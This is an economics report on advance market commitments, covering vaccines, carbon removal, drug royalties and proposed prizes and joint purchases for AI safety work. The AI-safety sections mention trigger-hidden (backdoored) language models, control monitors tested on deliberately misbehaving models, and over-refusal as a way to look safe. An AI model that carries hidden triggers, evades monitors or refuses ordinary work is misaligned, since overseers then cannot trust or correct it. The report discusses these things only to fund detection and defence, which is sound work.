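The donor's gains are net of the fund's cost. The per-dose subsidy and the proportional scheme each cost the donor $224 million a year, but the subsidy leaves the donor worse off than promising nothing. The all-or-nothing contract costs about half as much and secures the most vaccine.

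The all-or-nothing contract is harder to use than the table suggests. If it pays for capacity directly, the company could collect the money and sell the factory for another use, or build a poor one and abandon it. The donor also needs to know the company's costs to set the right payment. The expert group interviewed people in the industry and hired consultants, but still struggled to narrow the range of plausible production costs. A payment large enough to attract a high-cost producer would give a low-cost one extra profit.

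### Close and distant targets

The pneumococcal vaccine was a technologically close target. A version for the strains common in rich countries was already on sale, and versions for the strains in poor countries were in late-stage trials, so the main task was to get companies to build enough production capacity. A malaria vaccine was a distant target in 2004, because most of the research remained to be done.

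For a distant target, the size of the fund can matter more than the way it pays out. A subsidy per dose may not lead a company to build a larger factory, but it can give the company a reason to begin research, since the fund pays nothing without a product. In the first example, $200 million was enough to make a losing project break even.

The specification is harder to write for a distant target. Suppose a company could make, at almost no cost, a vaccine that met the written terms but helped nobody. The donor should reject it, but the $200 million is locked in the fund, and the two sides can release it only by agreeing to a sale. Both would gain by trading the useless vaccine and splitting the money. The company would make $100 million, while it would make nothing from a useful vaccine that only covered its costs. Enlarging the fund would not help, because it would increase the reward for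 both vaccines equally.

Kremer and colleagues' solution is to make the countries that receive the vaccine pay a small part of the price. A government won't spend its own money on a vaccine that doesn't work, so the company earns nothing from making one. They call this copayment a "kill switch". Giving the donor wide discretion to reject products instead would bring back the hold-up problem, because the donor could threaten to turn down a good vaccine unless the company lowered its price.

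A target that is years from production can sometimes cost the donor less than a closer one, even though the donor also has to pay for research. At that stage, the company may know no more about its future costs than the donor does, so it can't use inside knowledge to get a better deal. Whether this saves money depends on how expensive the research is.

*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), a separate review of the pneumococcal programme, discusses how many suppliers to reward. Having several suppliers can keep prices down and protect against interruptions. But if donors reserve part of the money for later entrants, they reduce the reward for being first, and that reward matters most when no product exists yet. Rewarding several developers of a product that is far from ready could therefore raise the total cost considerably.

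Political pressure tends to favour close targets, meaning products that are nearly developed. Companies with such products have more reason to lobby than researchers with an early idea, and they may push for specifications that exclude their rivals. Politicians also prefer results that arrive while they are in office. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several AMCs together, some for close targets and some for distant ones.

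### What the pneumococcal programme bought

The first contracts went to GSK and Pfizer in March 2010. The contract terms come from Gavi's *1st supply agreements*, which covers all five rounds.

| Year | Supplier | Doses promised per year | Price cap at signing | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | GSK and Pfizer | 30 million each | $3.50 | $225 million each |
| 2011 | GSK and Pfizer | 18 million each | $3.50 | $135 million each |
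| 2013 | GSK | 24 million | $3.40 | $180 million |
| 2013 | Pfizer | 26 million | $3.40 | $195 million |
| 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | $2.95 | $142.5 million |
| 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10 million | $2.00 | $75 million |

The contracts total 175 million doses a year, which is 87.5 percent of the target, and they account for the same percentage of the fund. Donors moved the remaining money to COVID-19 vaccines.

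Pfizer first cut its price when Gavi strengthened its guarantee, promising to cover 80 percent of the quantities Pfizer was contracted to supply from 2013 to 2015. Pfizer lowered its price to $3.40 and then to $3.30, including on doses still due under its earlier contracts. The company was evidently willing to accept a lower price for more certain sales.

UNICEF left 70 percent of the fund unallocated after the first round, hoping to attract new manufacturers and get lower prices later. Kremer and colleagues think that offering the money faster could have protected more children in the early years, but that holding it back may have encouraged the Serum Institute to enter the market. The institute's vaccine had also received substantial grant funding, so the AMC was not its only incentive.

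By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine. Coverage reached nearly half of the target children by 2018, which was higher than in the rest of the world. India lowered the average because it began only in 2017, and in just five states. Precision Vaccinations (2021) reported that purchases through the AMC fell by 14 percent in 2020, to 139 million doses.

Countries paid about $0.20 a dose, and a lower copayment might have brought in India and other late adopters sooner. Kremer and colleagues calculate that abolishing the copayment would have been worthwhile if it had increased the number of children vaccinated by 5 percent, even if the money could otherwise have gone to a very effective health programme. A copayment can keep donors from funding a vaccine that countries don't want, but this safeguard had little value here because donors already had good evidence about the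 vaccines.

Kremer and colleagues estimate that immunising more than 150 million children saved 700,000 lives. They also cite an estimate that, at the programme's initial prices, vaccination cost $83 per disability-adjusted life year (DALY) averted. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death.

### How much the AMC changed

The estimate of 700,000 lives is for lives saved by the vaccine, not by the AMC. Donors might have bought the vaccine anyway, perhaps later or in smaller quantities. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable evidence of what would have happened without the commitment.

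They considered six vaccine programmes, and their best substitute is the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi supported purchases of it over a similar period but without an AMC. They ruled out the others, in part because three involved older vaccines and rich countries did not use the yellow fever vaccine widely enough to provide a comparison.

For each vaccine, they divided coverage in Gavi countries by coverage worldwide and tracked the ratio over time. Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the comparison vaccine. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread at the slower rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. At three doses per infant and 0.063 DALYs averted per dose, more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

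If the AMC caused the whole difference, the $1.5 billion fund bought those years for about $125 each, on top of the ordinary cost of the doses. If it caused only a tenth of the difference, each year cost $1,250, which is still within the World Health Organization's standard for a highly cost-effective programme, about $1,640 for these countries in 2009. The AMC would therefore meet that standard even if the comparison greatly overstates its effect, but not if the commitment had almost no effect.

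Three economists and policy researchers later published broadly favourable evaluations of the paper. One tried other vaccines as comparisons and found that they had lower coverage than the rotavirus vaccine, which suggests that choosing rotavirus did not exaggerate the result. The same evaluator warned that the estimate of health benefits per dose was old. Deaths and illness from pneumococcus had been falling in poor countries for two decades before the AMC, so each dose may have prevented less death and illness than Kremer and colleagues assumed. But their calculation leaves out any benefit from the vaccines arriving sooner.

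Gavi's final evaluation, completed in October 2021, drew on interviews with 71 experts and compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine and two others. Gavi reports that the AMC increased supply, especially up to about 2015, and probably raised coverage. But the evaluators thought demand might have been high even without the AMC because the disease was so serious. This also weakens the rotavirus comparison, since countries may have been keener to prevent pneumonia.

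The evaluators found no evidence that the AMC accelerated research on vaccines already in development. It did encourage manufacturers to put several doses in one vial, which lowered costs and helped them supply more. The main limit of the pneumococcal AMC as a precedent for funding research is that most of the research was finished before the programme began, so the programme could provide little evidence about whether a promise of future payment can start a new line of work.

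### The complaint about overpayment

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) set out the main criticisms in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020). Pfizer and GSK, the only suppliers until December 2019, received 82 percent of the fund. Their prices fell by only about 15 percent over the decade. MSF argues that the designers lacked the information and expertise to negotiate well, and that a lower cap might still have attracted both companies.

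The subsidy also failed to prevent shortages. Between 2012 and 2014, supply fell short by up to 29 million doses, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. According to MSF, 26 million children were born without access to it as a result. MSF blames early forecasts that underestimated demand, and says the companies built only enough capacity to meet their contracts. But Gavi's final evaluation found the forecasts too optimistic overall, which had made manufacturers trust them less.

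Kremer and colleagues reply that underpaying would have been a much worse mistake than overpaying. If donors offer too little and the companies refuse, children go without the vaccine, whereas offering too much uses up money that could have paid for other health care.

They compare the $3.50 price with a hypothetical price of $2.00. Suppose the donor's next-best health programme saves one DALY for every $1,000. The $1.50 saved on a dose would buy 0.0015 DALYs elsewhere. If the companies refused, each missing dose would lose 0.063 DALYs but free up $3.55, including distribution costs and other adjustments, which would buy back only 0.00355. The lower price is therefore worth trying only if the chance of refusal is below:

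0.0015 / (0.063 − 0.00355) = 2.5 percent

The result depends heavily on what else donors could do with the money. If another programme could save a DALY for $150, donors should have tried the lower price as long as the risk of refusal was below about 25 percent. The reply is much less persuasive for donors with such good alternatives.

Kremer and colleagues also point out that a company may refuse a price well above its manufacturing cost. It has to recover the cost of the factory, and it may worry that richer countries will demand the same discount. Lower-income countries in the Americas were paying at least $12 a dose outside the programme, and the US government was paying $137.

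They concede, however, that at least one company would probably have accepted less than $3.50. Both companies took part even though one probably had much higher costs, and both stayed when prices fell to around $3. The asymmetry justifies some margin above the expected cost, but it cannot show that the actual margin was reasonable. Requiring manufacturers to provide cost information, as MSF proposes, would reduce the uncertainty that makes a large margin necessary, if companies still took part.

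### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to accelerate COVID-19 vaccines. It used purchase contracts that resembled AMCs, with orders totalling $29.2 billion. In the best-known contract, it promised Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses, or $20 each, once the vaccine was licensed or authorised for emergency use. The government also had an option to buy more.

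Kremer and colleagues liken the Pfizer contract to the all-or-nothing design in their model because payment depended on a specified quantity. The government signed it while Pfizer still had considerable investment to make, so the promise of payment could influence both research and manufacturing. The programme negotiated separate prices with companies, whereas the pneumococcal AMC set one price cap for all companies. This approach prioritised speed over low cost.

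The first vaccine with a Warp Speed contract received emergency authorisation in December 2020, sooner than most analysts had expected. This is better evidence than the pneumococcal programme that purchase promises can speed up research, but their effect is difficult to separate from other factors. Companies already expected enormous demand because of the pandemic. The government also supported development directly, helped with distribution and gave some manufacturers enough financial security to expand production before they knew whether their vaccines worked.

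Earlier push funding also helped the companies respond quickly to a promise of payment in 2020. Public grants had supported decades of research behind the new vaccines, including work on the lipid nanoparticles that deliver their active ingredient into cells, so much of the basic science was already done.

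## Advance commitments to pay for AI safety results

A government could promise to pay for AI safety results out of taxes, a philanthropist out of wealth made in AI, and a developer out of its future budget. Only the developer's payments would come directly from its revenue. A donor who sells Anthropic shares to fund a prize, for example, is spending the money investors paid for those shares.

Google and Anthropic have committed part of their future budgets to carbon removal, a product that barely exists yet. They did so through Frontier, which buys carbon removal on behalf of a group of companies. Frontier is the closest model for AI developers that want to buy safety research together.

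### How Frontier pools companies' money

Frontier, which the payments company Stripe owns, announced its founding buyers in 2022 in *Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta, and McKinsey launch advance market commitment*. At the time, only about a dozen companies were trying to remove carbon dioxide permanently from the air, and they had few customers.

Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* explains how the commitment works. Each buyer decides how much to spend each year. Frontier adds up the amounts and looks for suppliers, with help from more than 60 technical reviewers. It arranges small advance purchases from early-stage companies. Larger suppliers get an offtake agreement, under which the buyers pay an agreed price for each ton after it is removed.

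Frontier calls this an AMC, but unlike the pneumococcal programme it selects its suppliers and agrees a separate price with each. Meeting the published criteria, such as storing carbon for more than 1,000 years, does not entitle a supplier to a contract. The buyers can therefore turn down a project that meets the criteria but looks unlikely to work, though a laboratory deciding whether to begin years of research has less assurance of a contract.

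In June 2026, Frontier announced $915 million in new commitments, which took its total to $1.8 billion (*$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth*). Anthropic was one of the buyers and, according to Quartz (2026), the first AI startup to join. Frontier had already reported over $1 billion in commitments before this round, so the new total is at least $100 million lower than expected. Frontier no longer lists Meta as a member, which may explain the difference. If so, a laboratory relying on a similar pool should find out whether members can leave.

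By October 2026 the buyers had signed contracts worth $679 million for 1.84 million tons, or about $370 a ton, according to Frontier's *Progress* page. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, 5 percent of the amount contracted. Frontier (2026) told its buyers in January that many companies had delivered late or fallen short because of slow verification, equipment problems and waits for storage sites. The buyers had limited their exposure, because $254 million of the $264 million they contracted in 2025 was in offtake agreements.

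Frontier's effect is harder to judge. Frontier (2025) reported that its buyers were the first customers of 26 of the 33 companies from which they had bought in advance. Some of those companies might otherwise have had no customer for years, but Frontier picks companies that look likely to succeed, so others might have found customers anyway. Hundreds of companies now work on carbon removal, but this may be partly because several governments have passed laws to support demand and more than 350 other corporate buyers have entered the market.

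### A government scheme with safety milestones

Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024), economists at the German research institute ZEW, propose in *Safe AI Made in the EU* that the EU pay for progress on AI safety. They argue that the EU mostly restricts and penalises unsafe AI, while its innovation programmes reward AI development in general.

The EU would define a series of milestones, each with a fixed reward. One milestone might require a model to answer users' factual questions with a certain level of accuracy. The first developer to reach a milestone would collect the reward, and the others could compete for the next one. Companies, universities and other institutions could take part, and a board of experts would advise on the milestones and the payments.

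Rehse and colleagues chose milestones because predictable gains in performance helped developers raise billions of dollars for larger models. Performance improves fairly predictably as a developer adds data and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Milestones would reward developers for finding ways to improve safety just as predictably. It is uncertain whether such methods exist for most kinds of safety. A developer might reach three milestones by refining one technique and find that the fourth needs a different idea.

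Paying for a score tempts people to raise the score without improving what it measures, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the EU measured safety by whether a model avoided certain words, developers could remove the words and leave the dangerous content. Rehse and colleagues would instead use red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A single trick would be less likely to satisfy testers who use different methods.

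The scheme also needs a measure of usefulness, because a model could be made safe by having it refuse every request. Rehse and colleagues suggest Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, and consider it difficult to game. This was probably too optimistic, since Meta took second place there in April 2025 with an unreleased version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation.

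Paying only the first developer to reach a milestone also encourages secrecy. *AI safety prizes* (Delaney, 2026), an essay on how donors could use prizes, warns that competing teams will hide early results and repeat one another's work. Delaney suggests smaller prizes for partial results, and even for informative failures, if the winners publish them. Rehse and colleagues mention that the EU could require open-source models, which would let every competitor start from the last winner's method. The reward would then have to cover what a developer gives up by publishing, which for the largest developers could be far more than the cost of the research.

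### Asking developers what reward they need

The EU would have to set the rewards without knowing developers' costs, and developers would have a strong incentive to exaggerate those costs if asked. Rehse and colleagues suggest a survey method called choice-matching, which Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Honesty via Choice-Matching* for questions whose answers nobody can check.

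Suppose a company wants honest ratings of a trial product. It asks each person for a rating, then lets them choose a gift from a list. Each person receives either their own choice or the choice of someone who gave the same rating. People who liked the trial product probably have similar tastes in gifts, so anyone who lies risks getting a gift that suits someone else.

Rehse and colleagues adapt this to AI developers as follows:

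1. The EU announces that it intends to commit substantial funding, and developers register. Only registered developers can win the next reward.
2. The EU asks a random selection of them for the smallest reward that would make them try to reach the milestone first.
3. It also asks how much they would pay for a batch of GPUs.
4. It matches each developer with one that named a similar reward, and offers the first developer GPUs at the price the second was willing to pay.
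5. It uses the stated minimum rewards to estimate how many developers a given reward would attract, and chooses the amount.

The method assumes that developers needing larger rewards also value GPUs more, because their plans use more computing power. Say a low-cost developer needs a reward of $20 million and values the GPUs at $4 million, while a high-cost developer needs $60 million and values them at $8 million. If the low-cost developer claims to need $60 million, the EU will match it with a high-cost one and charge it $8 million for GPUs it values at $4 million. This penalty works only if the developer has to buy, so Rehse and colleagues would ideally make the purchase compulsory.

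Rehse and colleagues expect the reverse to discourage developers from understating how much they need, but in their version a developer can profit by doing so. A high-cost developer that claims to need only $20 million pays $4 million for GPUs that are worth $8 million to it. The reward could then be too small to attract the developers it was meant for.

A version closer to the original theory would treat the matched developer's valuation as a bid instead of a price. The EU would draw a price at random, and the developer would buy at that price only if its bid was at least as high. A developer that bids more than the GPUs are worth to it may have to overpay, and one that bids less may miss a bargain. The table gives each developer's average gain from the GPUs if every price from zero to $10 million is equally likely.

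| Developer and answer | Match's valuation sets the price | Match's valuation is the bid |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost, tells the truth | $0 | $0.8 million |
| Low-cost, claims to need $60 million | Loses $4 million | $0 |
| High-cost, tells the truth | $0 | $3.2 million |
| High-cost, claims to need $20 million | $4 million | $2.4 million |

With bids, each developer does $0.8 million better by telling the truth. This may not be enough to deter exaggeration, because the survey also determines the size of a reward that the developers hope to win. If the low-cost developer has a 20 percent chance of winning and can raise the reward by $10 million by exaggerating, it gains $2 million on average. The EU could increase the penalty for exaggerating by offering a larger batch of GPUs, but this might turn the survey into a major hardware sale.

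The number of developers is another constraint. Cvitanić and colleagues show that the method needs at least two more respondents than possible answers, so developers can't name any figure they like. With eight developers, the EU could offer at most six ranges to choose from. Respondents also receive nothing unless the other respondents' choices cover every range.

Developers could defeat the survey by colluding, even if any developer that lied on its own would lose more in the GPU sale than it gained. Suppose there are six low-cost and two high-cost developers, and the only possible answers are $20 million and $60 million. The low-cost developers all agree to answer $60 million and the high-cost ones $20 million. The EU still matches each developer with others of its own kind, so none of them loses on the GPUs. But the EU now believes that it needs a $60 million reward to attract six competitors,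 when $20 million would have been enough.

The survey would then help to enforce the agreement, because a low-cost developer that answered truthfully would be matched with the high-cost ones and get worse terms on the GPUs. Cvitanić and colleagues acknowledge that swapped answers are stable in this way, but they see no advantage in them for respondents. In their setting, the answers don't determine a prize. They also consider the case where respondents cannot communicate, whereas the leading AI developers already meet through the Frontier Model Forum.

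Rehse and colleagues recognise the risk of collusion and think careful design could reduce it. *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences* (Zawojska and Krawczyk, 2026) provides some evidence that choice-matching affects people's answers. Respondents asked how much extra tax they would pay for solar panels in Warsaw's public spaces gave higher amounts with choice-matching than in an ordinary survey. However, nobody knows what they would really have paid, and there was no prize that their answers could push up.

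When in doubt, Rehse and colleagues would risk overpaying, as would the pneumococcal programme's defenders. Overpaying for the first milestone would be easier to correct than overpaying in a ten-year contract, because the EU could lower the next reward.

### Prizes from AI wealth

Delaney thinks prizes suit the new donors from AI companies. They may expect their investments to grow quickly, so he estimates that waiting to pay could let them fund more than twice as much. By then, AI systems might also help judge the entries. Researchers who worry about taking money from a developer's staff might be more comfortable with a prize with clear rules and independent judges.

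The financial advantage is partly a transfer from researchers to donors. While a donor's $100 million stays invested, somebody else has to pay for the research. A laboratory that has to borrow at a high rate to take part will need a larger prize, which could offset much of what the donor gained by waiting.

So far, AI safety prizes have been small. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, offered $250,000 for new ways to measure AI safety in a competition that closed in February 2025. Delaney describes a $50,000 contest in which the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hid a trigger in a language model and invited people to find it. Much larger proposals circulated on AI safety forums in 2026, including a prize of more than $100 million for one difficult goal, frequent bounties of $50,000 to $500,000, and a fund that would subsidise developers' use of approved safety tools.

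In 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities made a quick estimate of how much work a very large alignment prize might attract. It guessed that the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics had attracted 7 million hours of work in about 20 years, and that a reasonably successful alignment prize might attract a fortieth of that, or 175,000 hours. A $1 billion prize would then cost about $5,700 per hour of work. A $100 million prize would cost about $570 per hour if it attracted as much work, which Rethink Priorities thought quite likely.

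The estimate is rough, because mathematicians had reasons to work on those problems besides the $1 million prizes. It also assumes that somebody wins. If nobody did, the donor would keep the money and the researchers would go unpaid, so a field that relied on such prizes could find it hard to keep its staff.

The largest collection of ready-made pull funding schemes leaves out AI safety. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, published the collection in August 2026 from the work of its Market Shaping Accelerator, which designs such schemes. Funding them all would cost $10 billion to $12 billion, with more than four-fifths going to antiviral drugs and a universal COVID-19 vaccine. The rest covers other health problems, safe water and methane from livestock. The accelerator says it could support many more innovations, so the omission does not necessarily mean that it considered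 and rejected AI safety.

CGD also proposes a permanent "AMC bank" that would hold donors' money, write standard contracts, arrange independent verification and make the payments. CGD argues that AMCs have remained rare partly because each one needs its own legal and financial arrangements. An AI safety programme would have the same problem, and its tests might need updating more often than those for a vaccine. Developers as well as donors could use the bank, which would act as the escrow account.

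### Which results a buyer can specify

Goodhart's law is easier to manage when the buyer knows exactly what it wants and can test for it. Delaney considers hardware verification the most promising area. For example, a data centre could install a device that lets its chips run existing AI models but not train new ones. A government could use the device to check that a developer was keeping an agreement to pause training. A buyer could offer a prize for a prototype or promise to purchase a fixed number of devices.

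| Target | What a buyer could specify | How to check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware verification | A device that prevents training, with limits on its cost and effect on speed | Engineers try to get round it | Nobody may want to install it without an international agreement |
| Security and audit tools | A tool that finds a set share of planted flaws | Test it on flaws the supplier hasn't seen | Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones |
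| AI control | A weaker model that catches a stronger one's harmful actions, within a computing budget | Test it on a model trained to misbehave | Later models may misbehave in ways the test lacks |
| Interpretability tasks | An explanation of one behaviour, such as a hidden trigger | Compare it with the known answer | The method may not work on other behaviours |
| Alignment as a whole | Agreement among experts that someone has solved it | A panel of judges | Experts disagree about what a solution would look like |

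Interpretability is the study of how models work internally. An interpretability contest to find a trigger hidden in a model is easy to judge because the organisers put the trigger there. But Delaney warns that the field changes direction quickly, so a prize tied to one technique could be irrelevant a year later. A buyer can reduce this risk by specifying the behaviour to explain and letting researchers choose the technique.

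Alignment as a whole is much harder to specify. Delaney imagines a prize of billions of dollars that a diverse panel would award only if it was highly confident that someone had solved the problem, but he prefers to reward smaller advances toward that goal. Rethink Priorities adds that outsiders won't spend years on a question if they can't tell what would satisfy the judges. It recommends engineering tasks whose solutions clearly either work or don't, and having a sceptic challenge the question before the prize is announced.

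The easiest results to specify aren't always the most important. A buyer that funds only what it can test precisely may draw researchers away from harder questions about whether a model's goals are safe. Advance commitments would therefore suit tools and devices better than basic theory, which would still need grants.

### A joint order for an audit tool

Suppose five developers want a tool that searches AI models for hidden harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. No such tool is reliable enough yet, so they agree to buy one from any supplier that meets their terms.

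| Term | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Specification | Finds at least 45 of 50 hidden behaviours that an independent institute has planted in test models, and wrongly flags no more than 2 of 50 clean models |
| Price | $250,000 for each audit |
| Volume | 80 audits a year for five years |
| Maximum payout | $20 million a year, $100 million in total |
| When the developers pay | After the supplier completes each audit, as long as the tool has passed that year's test |
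| If no tool passes within three years | The agreement ends and nobody pays |

Developers with revenue in the billions could easily afford this. If the supplier completed only 50 audits in a year, the developers would owe $12.5 million. Frontier's *Offtake agreement template* (2025) works the same way, since buyers pay only for what the supplier delivers and needn't accept deliveries after the contract ends.

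If each audit costs $50,000 to run, the supplier earns $200,000 per audit, or $16 million a year, towards the cost of developing the tool. Suppose development takes two years and investors want a return of 15 percent a year. The five years of earnings that follow are worth $40.6 million today, or $20.3 million if the tool has only a 50 percent chance of passing. A company that expected to spend $30 million on development would not start. To attract it, the AI developers would have to raise the price to about $346,000 an audit, which would bring the maximum payout to $138 million.

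If two suppliers qualified and shared the orders equally, each would earn half as much. A company that expected a rival to succeed would therefore need an even higher price. The developers could promise all the orders to the first supplier to pass, but then they would all depend on a single tool, and if it missed hidden behaviour in one developer's models, it would probably miss it in the others' too.

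A supplier could game the specification by studying how the institute plants hidden behaviours and building a tool that detects only behaviours planted that way. Several teams should therefore plant the behaviours, using methods they keep secret and change every year. Frontier handles changing standards by publishing a dated list of the versions of each carbon measurement protocol it accepts. The institute could publish dated versions of the general test rules while keeping the test models secret.

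The buyers also have a conflict of interest. A developer might prefer a weak audit tool, because a good one could delay a product launch. Making the user pay part of the price, as the vaccine programme did, would therefore be a poor safeguard here. The institute should have the final say on whether a tool qualifies, and developers should have no right to reject one that passes. Developers should also have to audit their most capable models, or they could use up the 80 audits on harmless ones.

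Each developer would also be tempted to let the others pay. A company outside the group could wait until the tool existed and then buy audits without an advance commitment. It would also benefit from a lower risk of an accident that damaged the whole industry. Carbon removal has a similar problem. Every company benefits from a more stable climate, but Microsoft bought roughly 90 percent of all carbon removal credits in 2025, according to the market review *Reflecting on Progress*.

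Frontier's template has a clause that would help. If a supplier sells to someone else at a lower price, the original buyers' price falls to match, unless the other customer has ordered much more. This would make it hard for an outsider to get a discount, though the agreement should exempt universities and nonprofits so that they could still buy audits cheaply. As in the windfall clause model, the developers could also make the agreement conditional, taking effect only if at least four of the five signed. Each would then know that refusing might leave everyone without the tool.

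Developers could manage the purchase through an existing organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, while the independent institute would still run the tests. The Forum took over the AI Safety Fund in 2025, when the fund's original manager, the Meridian Institute, began to close.

### Combining grants and rewards

A small nonprofit that could build the audit tool might not be able to wait two years for its first payment. If it had no outside financier, the buyers could give it a grant as well as the promise of payment. Frontier does something similar by making advance purchases from young companies and offering larger contracts to established ones.

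Sayed and Snyder (2026), in *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation*, analyse when such a combination is cheapest. In their model, each research team knows its own costs and chance of success, but the funder doesn't. The funder offers a grant R to every team that takes part and a reward x to each that succeeds. A team with cost c and a probability of success p takes part when:

R + p × x ≥ c

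Two hypothetical teams would each need $4 million for their research. One has an 80 percent chance of success and the other 10 percent, but the funder cannot tell them apart. A $4 million grant attracts both, so the funder spends $8 million for an 82 percent chance that at least one succeeds. A reward of $5.25 million, paid only for success, attracts only the stronger team, which would receive $4.2 million on average. The funder gets an 80 percent chance of success for about half the money.

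Now suppose the stronger team has only $1 million in the bank. It can't finance the work on the promise of a reward alone, but it could proceed with a $3 million grant and a $1.5 million reward. It again expects $4.2 million on average. The weaker team would expect only $3.15 million, less than its costs, so it would still stay out. The grant covers the stronger team's cash shortfall, while paying the rest as a reward still discourages teams that don't believe in their own project.

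A dishonest team could take the $3 million and do no research. Sayed and Snyder assume this doesn't happen. They also leave out cash shortages, which they say would require a minimum grant. In practice, the funder could pay the grant in instalments as the team showed progress.

Sayed and Snyder find that the cheapest combination of grants and rewards nearly always includes some reward for success. Whether it should also include a grant depends on how costs vary among teams. Their result on reserves could matter more to developers, who may have to set money aside years in advance. If four teams each have a 50 percent chance of success and the funder promises $10 million to each that succeeds, it has to reserve $40 million. A single pot of $21.3 million, shared equally among the successful teams, would also pay each successful team $10 million on average. But a team that dislikes risk might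 want a larger pot, because it would receive only $5.3 million if all four succeeded.

Rewards alone become expensive when few teams can do the work or the funder needs to be almost certain of success. The funder then has to attract even teams with poor prospects, and the reward must be very large to interest them because they will probably never collect it. Sayed and Snyder find that grants alone are cheaper in those cases. If only three or four laboratories could tackle a safety problem, and developers needed to solve it before releasing a dangerous model, giving every laboratory a grant could be cheaper than offering a reward.

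## Royalties on revenue, as used to finance drug development

Royalty payments rise and fall with sales, so the payer owes less in a bad year. Drug companies already raise billions of dollars a year against royalties. Investors made 133 such deals worth $32.7 billion between 2020 and 2025, including $7.1 billion in 2025, according to *Royalty Finance in Life Sciences* (2026), a market survey by the law firm Gibson Dunn. Royalty Pharma's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives a higher 2025 total of $10.0 billion, probably because it includes more kinds of deal. Royalty Pharma is the largest buyer and accounts for 54 percent of the deal value in Gibson Dunn's survey.

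### Selling an old royalty or creating a new one

Several organisations usually help develop a new drug. A university might make the discovery and license it to a small biotechnology company, which runs the early trials and licenses the drug to a large manufacturer. The university and the small company often keep a royalty on the eventual sales. They can collect it for years or sell it to an investor for a lump sum. Gibson Dunn calls such a sale a traditional royalty deal, and 84 of its 133 deals were of this kind. In late 2025, for example, BeOne Medicines made a $950 million deal with Royalty Pharma over its royalty on Imdelltra, a cancer drug that Amgen sells.

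In a synthetic royalty, a company creates a new royalty on its own future sales in return for cash now. These make up about a third of deals each year. Denali Therapeutics agreed to sell Royalty Pharma one on Avlayah, its treatment for Hunter syndrome, a rare childhood disease. When American regulators approved the drug in March 2026, Royalty Pharma paid Denali $200 million in return for 9.25 percent of worldwide sales. It will pay another $75 million if European regulators approve the drug by the end of 2029 (Royalty Pharma, *Pre-Quarterly Results Communication*, 2026).

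A company that raises money this way doesn't have to issue new shares, and it usually accepts fewer restrictions than a bank would impose. If the drug sells badly, the investor earns less too.

### The terms of a deal

The best evidence on synthetic royalties is the *Fourth Annual Synthetic Royalty and Drug Development Financing Study* (2026) by Covington & Burling, another law firm. The study covers 67 deals of at least $25 million that listed biotechnology companies made between 2019 and 2025. Starting rates ranged from 1 to 17 percent of sales, with a median of 7 percent. Gibson Dunn gives the terms of several recent deals.

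| Company and investor | Cash for the company | Royalty rate | Return cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeBio and Blue Owl, 2024 | $500 million | 5%, possibly rising to 10% in 2027 | 1.9 times |
| Syndax and Royalty Pharma, 2024 | $350 million | 13.8% of US sales | 2.35 times |
| Denali and Royalty Pharma, 2025 | Up to $275 million | 9.25% | 2.5 times, or 3 times if repayment is slow |
| KalVista and DRI, 2024 | $179 million | 6% on the first $500 million of annual sales, 1.1% up to $750 million, then 0.25% | None |

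KalVista's royalty rate is lower on each higher tier of annual sales. On sales of $1 billion, it would owe $30 million on the first $500 million, $2.75 million on the next $250 million and about $0.6 million on the rest, or 3.3 percent overall. Falling rates let a company keep most of the revenue from a very successful drug, which limits the investor's gains even without a formal cap. Royalty rates in older licences often rise with sales instead. GSK pays 6.5 percent on the first $750 million of annual sales of its lung drug Trelegy, and 10 percent on sales above $2.25 billion.

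A return cap is the multiple of the sum invested at which royalty payments stop. If Royalty Pharma pays Denali only the first $200 million, a cap of 2.5 times ends the royalty payments at $500 million, after about $5.4 billion of sales. The cap limits the total paid but not the annual return. An investor who receives double the original sum in one payment earns 14.9 percent a year if the payment comes after five years, but 7.2 percent if it comes after ten. Denali's cap therefore rises to 3 times if Royalty Pharma has not received 2.5 times its investment by early 2039.

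Most capped deals also give the company a buy-back right, which lets it end the royalty early by paying an agreed sum. Covington & Burling found this right in 96 percent of capped deals but only 26 percent of uncapped ones, where it is harder to agree on what the rest of the royalty is worth. A company may want to end the royalty before being acquired.

In 82 percent of the deals, the investor had security, meaning a claim on the patents and other assets behind the drug if the company failed to pay. Many investors could also demand their money back, plus an agreed return, if the company broke certain promises or went bankrupt. Deals increasingly take the form of a true sale, in which the investor owns a share of the revenue and the company has no debt to repay. No bankruptcy court has yet ruled on whether that ownership holds.

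### Why the cap is higher for unproven drugs

The median cap in Covington & Burling's study was 2 times the investment for drugs that were approved or had completed their trials, and 4.25 times for drugs still in trials.

Suppose an investor wants to receive twice the original sum on average. If an approved drug is almost certain to sell well, a cap of 2 times the investment is just about enough. If a drug has a 47 percent chance of approval and pays nothing otherwise, the cap has to be 2 / 0.47, or about 4.25 times. Investors also wait longer for a drug in trials, so they may need a higher average payout or expect better odds than 47 percent. Only 9 percent of trial-stage deals required the company to repay the investor even if the drug failed, compared with roughly half of the deals for later-stage drugs.

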